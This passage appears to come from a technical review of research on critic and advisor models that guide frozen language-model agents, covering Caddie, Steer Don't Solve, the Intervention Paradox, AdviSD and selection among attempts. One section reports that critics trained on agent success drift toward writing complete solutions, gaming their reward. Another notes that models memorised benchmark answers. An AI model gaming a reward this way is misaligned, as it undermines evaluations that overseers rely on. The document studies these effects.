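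The high-level results are more informative because they preserve 57% of the detailed prompt's gain for Qwen3-32B and 65% for Qwen3-Next with almost no copying. But counting copied lines misses help that contains no code. A critic that writes that a function changes an object it should have copied first has found the bug and more or less designed the fix. The agent still has to write the patch, but the critic may have done the hardest part.

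A critic that supervises should help even with tasks it couldn't do itself, so the small critics are better evidence of supervision. A 4B model probably can't solve many of these problems alone, yet its advice helped agents with far more parameters. It would be useful to know how each critic scores as an agent on the same tasks. If a critic and an agent together solve problems that neither can solve alone, it is hard to explain that by the agent copying the critic's solutions.

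High-level advice from these small critics worked slightly better than detailed advice. Gandhi and colleagues trained one 8B critic on Opus's high-level critiques and another on its detailed ones. Qwen3-32B solved 13.8% of tasks with the high-level critic and 12.6% with the detailed one, while Qwen3-Next solved 25.2% and 24.6%. Gandhi and colleagues suggest that a small model can learn Opus's judgment about strategy more reliably than its knowledge of code. That is plausible, but the differences are only six and three tasks out of 500. The two critics may also have had different amounts of training data, since the CWM-32B runs yielded 4,532 high-level examples and only 3,135 detailed ones.

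### An unreliable benchmark and weak agents

OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) explains why the company stopped reporting scores on this benchmark. Reviewers examined 138 problems that one of OpenAI's models had failed to solve consistently, and found serious flaws in the tests or descriptions of 59.4% of them. The frontier models that OpenAI tested could also reproduce details of some problems or their reference solutions from memory. Epoch AI now labels the benchmark "Flawed" on its *SWE-bench Verified* page, and Vals AI stopped running it on new models after the top score reached 97%.

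Flawed tests matter less when comparing the same agent with and without a critic than when ranking frontier models, because they affect both sides of the comparison. Memorised solutions are a bigger concern. OpenAI got Claude Opus 4.5 to quote a comment from one reference solution word for word. If Opus 4.6 has also memorised some solutions, its detailed advice may sometimes repeat them for the agent to copy.

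The agents also scored much lower here than in other tests. GPT-OSS-120B solved 20.4% at medium reasoning effort, while SaylorTwift, in *Add evaluation results from GPT-OSS paper*, lists 52.6% at the same setting, from the model's official documentation. o3-mini solved 19.0% here, while OpenAI reports 49.3%. Different harnesses explain some of the difference, but Vals AI also used mini-SWE-agent, and GPT-OSS-120B solved 33.6% there without a critic, almost the same as the 34.8% it reached here with the trained critic.

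One possible reason is that Gandhi and colleagues limited each turn to 2,048 tokens of output, while Vals AI allowed the maximum. A tight limit could cut off a model's reasoning before it issues a command. Without a critic, GPT-OSS-20B repeated the same command three times in a row in 98.6% of its runs, which suggests a problem with the set-up as well as with the model's planning. The trained critics may have partly compensated for a poor match between agent and harness, but Gandhi and colleagues tested no other harness.

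The results also don't establish that such a critic would help a strong agent, because none of the six agents solved more than 22% of the tasks alone. If an agent solved 80% alone and the critic kept its average recovery rate of 16% and disruption rate of 17%, the agent would gain about 3 percentage points and lose about 14. The rates would probably change, though, since a stronger agent's successes may be harder to disrupt.

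## Caddie: a critic trained on whether the agent succeeds

The small critics in *Steer, Don't Solve* learned to imitate Opus's critiques, whether or not those critiques helped the agent. Polezhaev and colleagues instead train a critic called Caddie on the agent's results. A critique earns a reward if the agent completes the task after reading it. Retroformer and ECHO use a similar reward, but their critics review a finished attempt and the agent then starts again. Caddie advises the agent mid-attempt, and its training compares different critiques written at the same point.

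### One round of training

Both the critic and the agent start as copies of Qwen3-4B. The agent stays frozen. One round of training goes as follows:

1. The agent works on a task up to a step drawn at random from a set window, which is steps 1 to 10 for question answering.
2. The critic reads the prefix and writes 16 critiques, each with a short analysis and some advice. The prompt tells it not to do the task itself.
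3. The harness makes a copy of the prefix for each critique, appends the critique, and lets the agent continue to the end.
4. Each critique earns a reward that depends on how its continuation ended.
5. An update to the critic makes the critiques with above-average rewards more likely and the others less likely.

If each critique gets N continuations, the reward for critique i is

Rᵢ = (1/N) Σₙ R(τᵢₙ)

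where τᵢₙ is the full trajectory of the nth continuation, and R is 1 for a success and 0 for a failure. The training then compares the critique with the rest of its group:

Aᵢ = (Rᵢ − μ) / σ

Here μ and σ are the mean and standard deviation of the 16 rewards. The result, called the advantage, applies to every token of the critique. GRPO makes the same comparison in ECHO.

Suppose 4 of the 16 continuations succeed. The mean is 0.25 and the standard deviation is about 0.43, so each of the four successful critiques has an advantage of 1.73 and each of the other twelve has −0.58. If all 16 succeed or all fail, the group contains no information and the training procedure discards it.

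A single continuation is a noisy test of a critique. If the agent succeeds 60% of the time after a critique, the critique still gets a reward of zero in 40% of cases. Averaging the reward over five continuations cuts its variance to a fifth, but final performance was similar, so Polezhaev and colleagues used one continuation in the main experiments.

Because the main version of Caddie compares critiques only with each other, it learns which advice works best but not when to give none. Suppose the agent would succeed half the time without advice, and the 16 critiques lower that to between 20% and 40%. The critiques at 40% still tend to get a positive advantage, although giving no advice would have been better. Polezhaev and colleagues also tried subtracting the agent's success rate without a critique instead of the group's mean. That version improved quickly and later fell behind, but the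 comparison covered only 20 tasks.

### Who decides when the critic speaks

Training uses the windowed rule, with one critique at a random step. The probabilistic rule calls the critic at each step with a fixed probability. Both rules work without changing the agent's prompt, but they don't depend on how the run is going. The third rule, self-call, gives the agent a tool for requesting a critique. The agent can't ask a specific question, so the critic responds only to the history. The main tests use self-call and allow up to three critiques per attempt.

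The timing of a critique can greatly affect how often the agent succeeds. In extra runs on MuSiQue, a set of questions that each require two to four linked facts, Qwen3-4B succeeded 17.75% of the time with one critique at step 3, 30.88% with one at step 4 and 33.69% with one at step 5. A larger agent did best with a critique at step 4. On airline customer-service tasks, a critique at step 2 can stop the agent from pursuing the wrong database entry, but by step 3 the agent may already have committed to that entry. Other timing differences are hard to explain from the trajectories.

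Self-call avoids having to pick a step, but it relies on the agent to ask. Asawa, Zhu and colleagues (2025), in *How to Train Your Advisor*, tried a similar tool and found that frontier models rarely used it. Caddie's prompts strongly encourage the agent to call the critic, so its choice is largely about when to ask. The MuSiQue prompt describes the critic as very important and suggests at least one call, and the ALFWorld prompt presents reviews as part of the normal workflow.

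The critic can also decide when to warn the agent. In *Steering Black-Box Large Language Model Agents with Pitfall Anticipation World Model*, Wang, Ding and colleagues (2026) train a guide model that reads the agent's proposed action and either lets it pass or warns of a failure some steps ahead. In their pilot study on SciWorld, a frozen Claude Sonnet 4.5 agent scored 66.7% with guidance at every step. With only the warnings, it scored 65.2% and needed about a quarter fewer agent calls. The final guide first imitates labelled warnings and then trains on task outcomes, as Caddie does. It raised the agent's score from 54.6% to 78.9% on SciWorld and from 72.7% to 80.4% on WebArena-Lite, a set of web tasks. This is better evidence that a trained critic can help a strong agent than the results in *Steer, Don't Solve*, which tested only weak agents.

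### Results with the agent from training

Polezhaev and colleagues trained separate critics for two versions of MuSiQue and for ALFWorld. In the attached version of MuSiQue, the agent searches 20 passages supplied with the question, while in the other it searches Wikipedia. The table shows success rates for Qwen3-4B over eight runs of each task. Kimi K3, one of the comparison critics, has about 700 times as many parameters as Caddie, based on the count of 2.8 trillion given in *The Reaction of Financial Markets to the Releases of DeepSeek R1* (2026).

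| Critic | MuSiQue, attached | MuSiQue, Wikipedia | ALFWorld |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 21.56% | 10.38% | 23.79% |
| Untrained Qwen3-4B | 23.25% | 16.06% | 20.24% |
| Untrained Kimi K3 | 29.13% | 19.19% | 30.22% |
| Caddie | 46.88% | 21.13% | 49.72% |

The second row is the fairest comparison, because the untrained critic is the same model as Caddie before training and the agent can call it equally often. Training added about 24 points on attached passages, 29 on ALFWorld and only 5 on Wikipedia. On Wikipedia, Caddie also leads Kimi K3 by only two points, which is within the margin of error.

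The ALFWorld critic trained on three of the six kinds of household task, in runs of at most 12 actions. It was tested on all six kinds, in runs of up to 50 actions, so it learned more than a few fixed routines. But the agent it critiqued was weak to begin with, whereas ICRL's trained solver reached 90.5% on ALFWorld without a critique.

### Other agents, including Kimi K3

Next, Polezhaev and colleagues gave the two MuSiQue critics to agents that had played no part in the training.

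| Agent | No critic | Untrained Qwen3-4B | Untrained Kimi K3 | Caddie |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Attached passages** | | | | |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B | 28.44% | 34.75% | 36.00% | 41.63% |
| Qwen3.8-27B | 46.63% | 45.31% | 41.13% | 55.94% |
| Kimi K3 | 38.56% | 34.44% | 30.19% | 51.00% |
| **Wikipedia** | | | | |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B | 19.94% | 20.50% | 20.06% | 20.75% |
| Qwen3.8-27B | 26.69% | 23.69% | 21.44% | 27.50% |
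| Kimi K3 | 20.06% | 19.75% | 18.75% | 26.25% |

On attached passages, Caddie added 9 to 13 points to every agent's score. On Wikipedia, it added 6 points to Kimi K3's score and less than one point to each of the others, which is no clear gain. The Qwen3.8-27B result is also fragile. In extra runs with at most one critique, that agent scored 25.94% when the critique came at step 4 and 19.06% when the agent chose the timing. Both scores are below its score without a critic in the main test.

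The paper's abstract highlights that Qwen3-4B with Caddie (46.88%) beats Kimi K3 alone (38.56%). But Kimi K3 also trailed Qwen3.8-27B by 8 points, which is odd for a model that was close to the frontier at its release. Models were limited to 8,192 tokens of context, were told to use at most 60 words of reasoning per turn, and got credit only for answers that matched a reference after minor clean-up. Kimi K3's low score may reflect those rules as much as its ability to answer the questions.

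### When a model advises itself

In five cases across the two tables, the same untrained model acted as both agent and critic. Kimi K3's own critiques lowered its score from 38.56% to 30.19% on attached passages, and from 20.06% to 18.75% on Wikipedia. The drop on attached passages equals 22% of the tasks it completed alone, so the disruption rate there was at least 22%. If the critiques also rescued 10% of the failures, the disruption rate was about 38%.

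Critiquing its own work raised Qwen3-4B's score by 5.7 points on Wikipedia and 1.7 on attached passages, but lowered it by 3.6 on ALFWorld. The last two changes are small compared with the standard errors, so the safest reading is that self-critique helped this agent only on Wikipedia.

A model's inability to detect its own mistakes doesn't explain the losses well, because critiques from a different model also lowered scores. Kimi K3's critiques lowered Qwen3.8-27B's score by more than 5 points in both settings, and Qwen3-4B's critiques lowered Kimi K3's by 4 points on attached passages. On those passages, untrained critics hurt the two agents with the highest scores and helped the two with the lowest, which had few successes to lose, as in *Steer, Don't Solve*.

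The most likely cause of the harm is the content of Kimi K3's own critiques. The procedure could also contribute, because critiques take up space in a short context and the agent's prompt changes when it has a critic to call. But Caddie works under the same rules and raised Kimi K3 to 51.00%, so Kimi K3 can evidently use good advice.

Self-advice did less harm in *AdviSD* (Agrawal, Cui and colleagues, 2026). On BFCL-v3, a benchmark of tool use over several turns, Gemini 3.7 Flash rose from 57.8% to 59.2% with its own advice, and Claude Sonnet 4.6 rose from 54.9% to 60.4%. Across four other benchmarks, Gemini lost an average of 0.4 points and Claude gained 0.4, but some individual changes were large. Gemini gained 5 points on airline customer service and lost 8 on telecom. These results may be milder than Kimi K3's because the advisor could choose before each step whether to give advice.

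### Customer service and web research

Polezhaev and colleagues also tested the MuSiQue critics on DeepDive and τ³, whose tasks are unlike those the critics were trained on. DeepDive consists of hard questions that require web search, and τ³ is an updated version of the customer-service tests in τ²-Bench.

| Agent and critic | DeepDive | τ³ Retail | τ³ Airline |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B, no critic | 26.95% | 44.69% | 31.25% |
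| Qwen3-4B, Caddie (attached) | 29.10% | 45.00% | 37.50% |
| Qwen3-4B, Caddie (Wikipedia) | 34.38% | 48.75% | 36.88% |
| Qwen3.8-27B, no critic | 48.83% | 50.31% | 74.38% |
| Qwen3.8-27B, untrained Kimi K3 | 41.80% | 59.69% | 62.50% |
| Qwen3.8-27B, Caddie (attached) | 44.53% | 59.06% | 75.63% |
| Qwen3.8-27B, Caddie (Wikipedia) | 49.80% | 58.12% | 78.12% |

Agents scored higher with the critic trained on Wikipedia search than with no critic in all six cases. The critic trained on attached passages lowered Qwen3.8-27B's DeepDive score by 4 points. With an untrained Kimi K3 as critic, Qwen3.8-27B got its best retail score, but its airline score fell by 12 points, so a generally capable model does not always give useful advice, even within customer service.

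These tests are small, with 64, 40 and 20 tasks. The gain of 3.7 points on airline tasks is six more successful runs out of 160. The published standard errors measure how much the totals vary when the agent repeats the same tasks, not how much they would vary with a different 20 tasks.

In one airline case, Caddie recommended a step that seemed wrong by itself but worked as part of the whole plan. A customer with a Basic Economy ticket wanted a cheaper nonstop flight, but the airline's rules required an upgrade before any change of flight. With advice from an untrained Qwen3-4B, the agent decided that the upgrade charge exceeded the customer's budget and handed the case to a human. Caddie advised the agent to upgrade the ticket first and then change the flight. The agent did both, and the customer saved more on the new flight than the upgrade cost.

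### Search more, or stop and answer

On DeepDive, Caddie's advice was mostly of two kinds: look for a specific piece of evidence, or stop and answer. Which kind was associated with more success depended on the agent. Qwen3-4B tended to answer before it had enough evidence, and it did best when told what to search for next. Qwen3.8-27B tended to keep searching after it had found the answer, and it did best when told to stop and answer. A standing instruction to search more would help the small agent but distract the large one, whereas a critic that reads the trajectory can check whether the evidence is already there.

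In one task, the agent had to find the exact title of a 2019 paper about the reliability of computer networks. It had already retrieved the right title, author and journal. An untrained critic advised it to check a co-author's link to Stanford. The agent used the rest of its budget on that and never submitted a valid title. In another run, Caddie told the agent to return the title, and the agent returned it.

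The evidence for this pattern is descriptive. The agents chose when to ask for help, so the runs that received a given kind of advice are not a random sample. Polezhaev and colleagues don't present the comparison as proof of causation.

### Training the agent first

A critic helped even after the agent itself had been trained. Polezhaev and colleagues trained Qwen3-4B on attached passages until it stopped improving, at 49.69%, slightly better than the untrained agent with Caddie. They then froze it and trained a new critic on its continuations. With that critic, the agent reached 63.56%.

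The original critic, which was trained with the untrained agent, added only 2 points to the trained agent's score. This fits ECHO's argument about stale advice. On Wikipedia, however, the original critic added 4.8 points and the new critic added 3.7, so the original critic's advice was still useful there.

Asawa and colleagues also found that training the model directly worked better than training only a critic. On translation from Kalamang, a language with very few speakers, training a 7-billion-parameter model raised its score from 31.2 to 42.4 on a measure of similarity to a reference translation. Training a 3-billion-parameter advisor for the model instead raised the score to 39.0.

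### Advisor Models and the question of credit

Advisor Models, an earlier method by Asawa and colleagues, also trains a small model on the results of a frozen one. It differs from Caddie mainly in when the advice arrives and how training assigns credit to that advice.

In Advisor Models, the advisor gives advice before the agent answers, after a complete first attempt, or, for coding agents, every five steps. For tax questions, it reviewed a first attempt. GPT-4.1 mini answered 64.8% of the questions correctly on its own, 52.0% with an untrained advisor, and 76.8% with a trained one. The same trained advisor raised GPT-5.2's accuracy from 67.2% to 85.6%, though the test had only 25 questions.

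For coding, the aim was to finish in fewer steps. The trained advisor cut Gemini 2.5 Flash from 19.1 steps to 14.4 and left its success rate at 61.2%. An untrained advisor cut the steps even further, to 13.7, but success fell to 52.6%. (The paper's abstract credits Gemini 3 Pro with a 24.6% reduction in steps, but its detailed results give 17% for that model.)

When an agent gets one piece of advice per answer, it is fairly easy to tell which advice worked. But a coding run may contain four pieces of advice and have only one final result, so if the third piece ruins the run, training makes all four less likely. Caddie avoids this by starting all 16 continuations from the same prefix and giving each a single critique, so they differ only because of the critique and chance. As a result, the critic is not trained to follow up on its own earlier advice, although it may give advice up to three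 times in use.

Agrawal and colleagues illustrate the problem with an agent that searches for flights reliably but sometimes guesses the passenger's identifier when it books. The useful correction is to look up the identifier. More advice about the search would be valid but change nothing, and the final reward doesn't show which correction is needed. In their method, AdviSD, a stronger model reads each imperfect run and flags up to five moments where the advice should have been different. The advisor then trains on the outcome and on the corrections at selected moments, with selection favoring those where the original advice strongly changed the advisor's prediction of what the agent would do.

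On BFCL-v3, AdviSD scored 67.8% with Gemini and 63.1% with Claude, compared with 61.4% and 58.9% for training on outcomes alone. When the corrections came from a random selection of the flagged moments, the scores were only 62.9% and 60.6%. So more precise credit can improve on outcome training, at least when all the advice in a run shares one reward. No experiment has compared AdviSD with Caddie's branching.

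### A critic that gives away the answer

Caddie's reward doesn't distinguish between advice and a finished solution. Suppose a good hint lets the agent solve a mathematics problem 60% of the time, while the agent copies a complete, correct solution every time. The hint earns an average reward of 0.6 and the solution earns 1, so training favours the solution. When Polezhaev and colleagues trained critics on step-by-step mathematics, within a few hundred training steps the critics were increasingly writing solutions for the agent to follow. Because these critics had learned to solve the problems themselves, there is little reason to expect what they learned to help another agent on other tasks.

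For this reason they recommend the method for tasks where the agent still has to gather information from its environment, because a critic can't dictate a fact that no one has looked up yet. They accept that the problem can still occur when the agent uses tools, and their own examples show why. In the search for the paper on network reliability, Caddie wrote out the full title, although the agent had already found it. In customer service, it often named the function to call and the values to enter. This is close to the backseat driving that Gandhi and colleagues observed with Opus, except that a 4-billion-parameter critic has far less knowledge of its own to pass on.

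### Judging the work as well as improving it

In *Critique-RL*, Xi, Huang and colleagues (2025) raise another objection to training on outcomes alone. They trained critics for mathematics problems in which a model answers, reads a critique and revises its answer. When the reward depended only on the revised answer, or on the change between the two answers, the critic became too cautious. It seldom led the model to abandon a correct answer, but it didn't get much better at fixing wrong ones. Putting extra weight on fixing wrong answers made the critic less cautious, but it also led the model to abandon correct ones. In each case the critic got better at recognising either correct or incorrect answers and worse at recognising the other kind.

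The proposed remedy is to train the critic first to judge whether an answer is right, then to give useful advice, while still rewarding correct judgments. With a 3-billion-parameter model on MATH, a set of competition problems, the critic's judgments were right 82.8% of the time, compared with 69.3% for the best critic trained on outcomes alone. The final answers improved less, from 46.1% correct to 48.6%. Without the first stage, scores were one point lower on MATH and three points lower on another set of problems, so the objection is sound but the practical difference was modest.

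Caddie has no such stage. It may have less need for one, because an agent in the middle of a task often has no answer to judge yet, and the agent can choose not to ask for advice. But the main results give only net success rates, so they don't show how many runs fail with the critic that would have succeeded without it.

### Rewinding the environment

Comparing 16 critiques during training requires returning the agent to the same situation 16 times. This is easy when the agent searches a fixed set of documents, because the harness can replay the prefix. For a coding agent, the harness has to restore files and running processes, and for an agent connected to outside services, restoring the situation may be impossible. Every continuation also has to run to the end of the task, and the MuSiQue critics needed about 2,000 training steps. As with ICRL, these requirements apply only during training.

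All the trained critics had 4 billion parameters, so it is unknown whether a larger one would do better. Polezhaev and colleagues also did not compare Caddie with a scalar verifier such as AgentPRM. Both methods learn from final outcomes. A harness could use them together, with the critic proposing a change of plan and the verifier choosing among the actions that follow.

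## The Intervention Paradox: an accurate critic that lowered success

A harness can also use a score as an alarm, running a small model alongside the agent and stepping in when the predicted risk of failure gets too high. Vasudev, Russak and colleagues (2026) tested such an alarm in *The Intervention Paradox*. It predicted failure very well on held-out data, but using it lowered the success rate of one of their three agents on HotPotQA by more than 25 percentage points.

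### An alarm with an AUROC of 0.94

The critic is a version of Qwen3 with 0.6 billion parameters. It learned from 7,636 steps of agent runs on HotPotQA and GAIA, each labeled with the final result of its run. On held-out tasks, its area under the receiver operating characteristic curve (AUROC) was 0.94, which means it had a 94% chance of giving a randomly chosen failure a higher risk score than a randomly chosen success. Guessing gives an AUROC of 0.5, and a perfect ranking gives 1.0.

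AUROC measures only how well a critic ranks failures above successes. A critic can rank them almost perfectly and still flag both if both score above the threshold. The AUROC of 0.94 also comes from steps in just 21 tasks.

When the predicted chance of failure passed 60%, the harness intervened. In the rollback condition, it undid the agent's last action, restored the environment and let the agent try again. In the warning condition, it let the action stand and added a short message saying that the critic predicted failure and the agent should reconsider. The agent got no explanation of what was wrong in either condition. The harness could intervene up to three times per run, and a run could last up to 15 actions.

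Vasudev and colleagues tested both interventions with the critic's raw probabilities and with calibrated ones, rescaled for each agent to match the observed failure rates more closely. Calibration cut interventions per task from 2.50 to 0.73 for GLM-4.7, but only from 2.78 to 2.71 for MiniMax-M2.1.

### Recoveries against disruptions

Suppose an agent attempts N tasks alone, fails F of them and completes S. With the critic, C of the failures become successes and B of the successes become failures. The success rate then changes by (C − B)/N. With p = F/N for the baseline failure rate, r = C/F for the recovery rate and d = B/S for the disruption rate, this becomes

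change in success = p·r − (1 − p)·d

The change is positive when p·r is greater than (1 − p)·d, which rearranges to

p > d / (r + d)

In one run of 100 HotPotQA tasks, Qwen-3-8B completed 58 alone. Rollback recovered 7 of the 42 failures and disrupted 11 of the 58 successes, so the recovery rate r was 0.17, the disruption rate d was 0.19 and the threshold was 0.53. The agent's failure rate of 0.42 was below the threshold, and its score fell to 54.

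The small critics in *Steer, Don't Solve* easily met this condition. Their overall rates give a threshold of about 52%, and each of the six agents failed at least 78% of its tasks.

A high failure rate isn't enough if the agent can't recover, because the threshold is 100% when r is zero. Vasudev and colleagues also had Qwen-3-8B write software patches in a single attempt, without tools or debugging. It failed 90% of the 30 tasks, yet the warning changed nothing and rollback lowered success from 10.0% to 7.8%, a difference well within the noise.

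### The 50-task pilot

Since r and d differ between agents, Vasudev and colleagues recommend measuring them before deployment. A developer runs 50 to 100 tasks with and without the critic, works out the three rates, and turns the critic on only if p exceeds the threshold by a safety margin.

Their example is Qwen-3-8B on ALFWorld, with p = 0.89, r = 0.12 and d = 0.56. The threshold is 0.56/0.68, or 0.82, so the critic should help. The predicted gain is

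0.89 × 0.12 − 0.11 × 0.56 ≈ 0.045

or 4.5 points, and the measured gain with rollback was 4.7.

This close match is not evidence for the method, because both numbers come from the same pilot runs. The formula is true by definition, and the gap of 0.2 points comes from rounding. The real test is the full evaluation on 202 tasks, where the agent alone completed 5.8% of tasks, down from 10.7% in the pilot. The formula correctly predicts a gain, but with the pilot's values of r and d it predicts 8.1 points, whereas rollback gained at most 2.1.

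Small counts are a likely reason. The pilot's rates are consistent with 150 runs in which the critic recovered 16 of 134 failures and disrupted 9 of 16 successes. Nine out of 16 is compatible with a true disruption rate from about a third to three-quarters. A pilot of this size is therefore better at detecting a large drop in success than at confirming a small gain, and Vasudev and colleagues present it mainly as a way to find out when not to intervene.

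### Results with three agents

The table gives success rates in percent, averaged over two or three runs of each benchmark.

| Benchmark | Agent | No critic | Rollback | Rollback, calibrated | Warning | Warning, calibrated |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| HotPotQA | Qwen-3-8B | 57.0 | 53.3 | 54.7 | 51.3 | 49.7 |
| HotPotQA | GLM-4.7 | 70.3 | 70.3 | 68.7 | 67.3 | 66.7 |
| HotPotQA | MiniMax-M2.1 | 64.0 | 38.0 | 38.5 | 34.7 | 36.7 |
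| GAIA | Qwen-3-8B | 18.9 | 14.5 | 12.2 | 8.9 | 10.0 |
| GAIA | GLM-4.7 | 34.4 | 23.3 | 27.8 | 23.3 | 31.1 |
| GAIA | MiniMax-M2.1 | 46.7 | 13.3 | 16.7 | 12.2 | 14.4 |
| ALFWorld | Qwen-3-8B | 5.8 | 7.9 | 6.9 | 8.6 | 7.8 |
| ALFWorld | GLM-4.7 | 14.7 | 15.8 | 15.0 | 15.3 | 13.4 |
| ALFWorld | MiniMax-M2.1 | 16.1 | 16.6 | 15.8 | 15.3 | 16.5 |

None of the interventions beat the baseline on HotPotQA or GAIA. MiniMax-M2.1 lost 25.5 to 29.3 points on HotPotQA and at least 30 on GAIA, far more than chance could explain. The losses of the other two agents are less certain, because the HotPotQA experiment could reliably detect only differences of about 5 points or more, and the GAIA experiment, with 30 tasks, only differences of about 12 or more.

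On ALFWorld, where the agents nearly always fail, the largest gain was 2.8 points, for Qwen-3-8B with the uncalibrated warning. Its p-value of 0.014 is just above the 0.0125 threshold set by the paper's correction for four comparisons. Three of the 12 results in the paper's table are 0.3 to 1.3 points below the baseline, although Vasudev and colleagues write that no intervention lowered performance on this benchmark. Overall, the critic seems to have had little effect on ALFWorld in either direction.

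### Interrupting an agent that already had the answer

Every disruption that Vasudev and colleagues traced occurred on a task that the agent solved at step 0 or 1 without the critic. Asked for a Cantonese slang term for Westerners, Qwen-3-8B immediately gave the correct answer, "Gweilo". After three interventions, it gave Chinese characters instead of the English spelling and scored zero. Asked which star of the sitcom *Roseanne* appears in *Scream 2*, it again had the correct answer at once. The critic objected, the agent started searching, the critic objected to the search, and the agent ran out of steps without answering.

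Such spirals explain much of MiniMax-M2.1's collapse. On HotPotQA, the share of its runs that ended without an answer rose from 3.3% to 46.1%. A larger step budget or a limit of one intervention might have prevented some of these failures.

The interventions occasionally helped. When asked whether Nick Carter or Brady Seals had released more solo albums, Qwen-3-8B guessed Carter. The interventions led it to look this up, and it found the right answer.

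The critic was also much less accurate in use than its AUROC suggests. In the HotPotQA run with 11 disruptions, the harness intervened at least three times on 78 of the 100 tasks, although the agent alone failed only 42. So at least 36 of the 58 tasks that the agent would have solved alone got three or more interventions, and the first alarm on each of those was false. At step 0, the critic also has hardly any trajectory to review. A critic that reads only a question and a proposed answer has to be able to answer the question itself, which is hard for a model this small.

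### Threshold, size, wording and timing

Several follow-up experiments looked for a simple fix. Most used calibrated rollback with Qwen-3-8B on HotPotQA, where the agent alone scored 57.0%.

Changing the alarm threshold didn't help. Across six values from 0.4 to 0.9, the score varied between 43% and 54%, with the best result at 0.7 and no clear trend. In a test that replaced the critic's alarms with random ones at the same rate, the score was 49.0%, compared with 51.0% for the critic, so the critic's timing added about two points at most.

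Making the critic larger didn't help either. A 14-billion-parameter critic with the same training settings had an AUROC of 0.905, and the best of four versions reached 0.927. Vasudev and colleagues blame the limited variety of the training data. But they never let a 14B critic intervene, so the experiment shows only that more parameters did not make the critic better at predicting failure.

They then replaced the fixed warning with feedback written by the agent's own model. Qwen-3-8B's success rate rose from 49.7% to 54.0%, still below its baseline, and MiniMax-M2.1's fell from 36.7% to 24.7%. They describe this feedback as a short explanation that takes the task and trajectory into account, but the template in the paper's appendix contains only the predicted probability of failure and an instruction to stop, think harder and try something else. If the agents received only that text, the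 test compared a mild warning with a stern one.

With an alarm that could go off only after step 5, the agent scored 53.0%, four points below the baseline. This would be surprising if all the harm came from interrupting tasks that the agent solves by step 1, since those tasks end before the alarm can go off. On ALFWorld, the late alarm eliminated the gain from warnings and lowered the score with rollback to 4.3%, below the baseline.

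Chance probably accounts for part of these differences. The same calibrated setting scored 54.7% in the main experiment and 51% in the threshold test. Qwen-3-8B also scored 52.0% with a "silent" warning, compared with 57.0% at baseline. These two scores should have matched, because with a silent warning, as the paper describes it, the harness adds no message and does nothing else.

### Comparing two copies of the same run

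Xiao, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *When Harnesses Lose the Signal*, measured recoveries and disruptions with less noise. They paused a Qwen3-14B agent partway through ALFWorld tasks and continued from the same state twice, once with a refresh (an extra look at the surroundings) and once without. The agent always chose its most likely next token, so only the refresh could make the two continuations differ. In some runs, they had first shown the agent an outdated observation from two actions earlier.

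On 106 tasks, giving the agent a fresh look at the room when its observations were already correct produced 2 recoveries and 6 disruptions. When the observation was outdated, it produced 17 recoveries and 10 disruptions. Both net changes are compatible with zero, but their direction fits the formula. An extra observation can disrupt an agent that is doing well, even though it contains no criticism.

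On 67 tasks with correct observations, asking the agent to replan immediately lowered success by 15 points, compared with 9 for a refresh. The replanning request is the closest match to the bare warning, which also lowered success. With outdated observations, a refresh rescued ten tasks, but eight of those also succeeded when the harness made the same query and hid the result. The interruption itself therefore seems to have caused much of both the benefit and the harm.

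Xiao and colleagues then trained a policy to decide when to refresh. It estimates the chance that an observation is faulty, the chance of success without a refresh (p₀) and the chance with one (p₁). It refreshes only if the first two suggest trouble and

(1 − p₀)·p₁ − λ·p₀·(1 − p₁) ≥ 0

where λ = 2 gives possible disruptions twice the weight of possible recoveries. If a refresh would raise the chance of success from 60% to 70%, the left side is 0.28 − 0.36, and the policy leaves the agent alone in spite of the likely gain.

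Over 300 runs on new tasks, success rose from 70.3% to 73.3%, with 11 recoveries and 2 disruptions. The policy never interrupted an agent with correct observations. A simpler alarm that only detected faulty observations, and triggered about as often, raised success by 2.0 points, with 6 recoveries and no disruptions. The one-point difference is too small to show that predicting the effect of a refresh works better than detecting the fault.

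Flagging a real error can still do harm, because agents often fix their own mistakes. In *When to Intervene?*, Duan, Jia and colleagues (2026) identified 1,403 errors in 1,259 runs on computer and web tasks. The agents recovered from 725 of these errors without help, often within a few steps. They recovered from about 55% of the errors on computer tasks and 33% on web tasks. A critic therefore has to find the step that needs correcting and judge whether the agent will notice the error by itself.

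### Choosing between finished attempts

Vasudev and colleagues prefer to run the agent more than once without interruption and pick the best result. They used an oracle to estimate the most that intervention and selection could each gain on HotPotQA. The intervention oracle calls for a rollback only on tasks that the agent would fail on its own, and the selection oracle always picks the better of two finished attempts.

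| Success on HotPotQA | Qwen-3-8B | GLM-4.7 | MiniMax-M2.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| No critic | 57.0% | 70.3% | 64.0% |
| Oracle intervention | 64.7% | 75.0% | 68.0% |
| Oracle choice of two attempts | 68.0% | 77.0% | 75.0% |

Intervention could therefore add at most 4.0 to 7.7 points, and selection 6.7 to 11.0. With a perfect alarm, d is zero and the gain is p·r, so the recovery rate limits the gain. The table implies that rollback rescued about 18% of Qwen-3-8B's failures, while running the task again rescued about 26%. For MiniMax-M2.1, the figures are 11% and 31%. Rollback was therefore a poor way to save a failing run, even without its side effects. This limit applies only to rollback, and would be higher for a critic whose feedback rescued more failures.

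The last row also shows how much the results vary by chance. If, out of 100 tasks, a second run of Qwen-3-8B completes 11 that the first failed, it should also fail about 11 that the first completed, which is the number of disruptions in the worked example above. Unless the shared starting conditions kept the two runs similar, much of that agent's disruption rate may be chance variation between runs.

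Selection has its own drawbacks. The agent has to do the whole task at least twice, which is unsafe when actions can't be undone. *SWE-VERIFIER* (2026) notes that the choice comes after every attempt has finished, so it can't guide any of them. A real selector also gets only part of the oracle's gain. When Kwok and colleagues had Gemini 2.5 Flash choose among five attempts by GPT-5.5 at command-line tasks, success rose from 83.1% to 86.5%, with an oracle limit of 92.1%. On SWE-bench Verified, choosing among three attempts, each from a different model, gave 78.2%, which was 2.1 points above the models' average but only 1.4 above the best of them. The oracle limit there was 84.4%.

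Larger gains are possible with more attempts and a trained selector. In *SWE-RM*, Shum, Hui and colleagues (2025) trained a model to score whole coding trajectories and used it to choose among 32 attempts. This raised Qwen3-Coder-Flash from 51.6% to 62.0% on SWE-bench Verified and Qwen3-Coder-Max from 67.0% to 74.6%. In their comparison of training mixtures, the scorer that reached 62.0% had an AUROC of only 0.805, whereas an alarm with an AUROC of 0.94 lowered success. AUROCs from different datasets aren't strictly comparable. However, the scorer only chooses among finished attempts, so its mistakes can't derail a run in progress.

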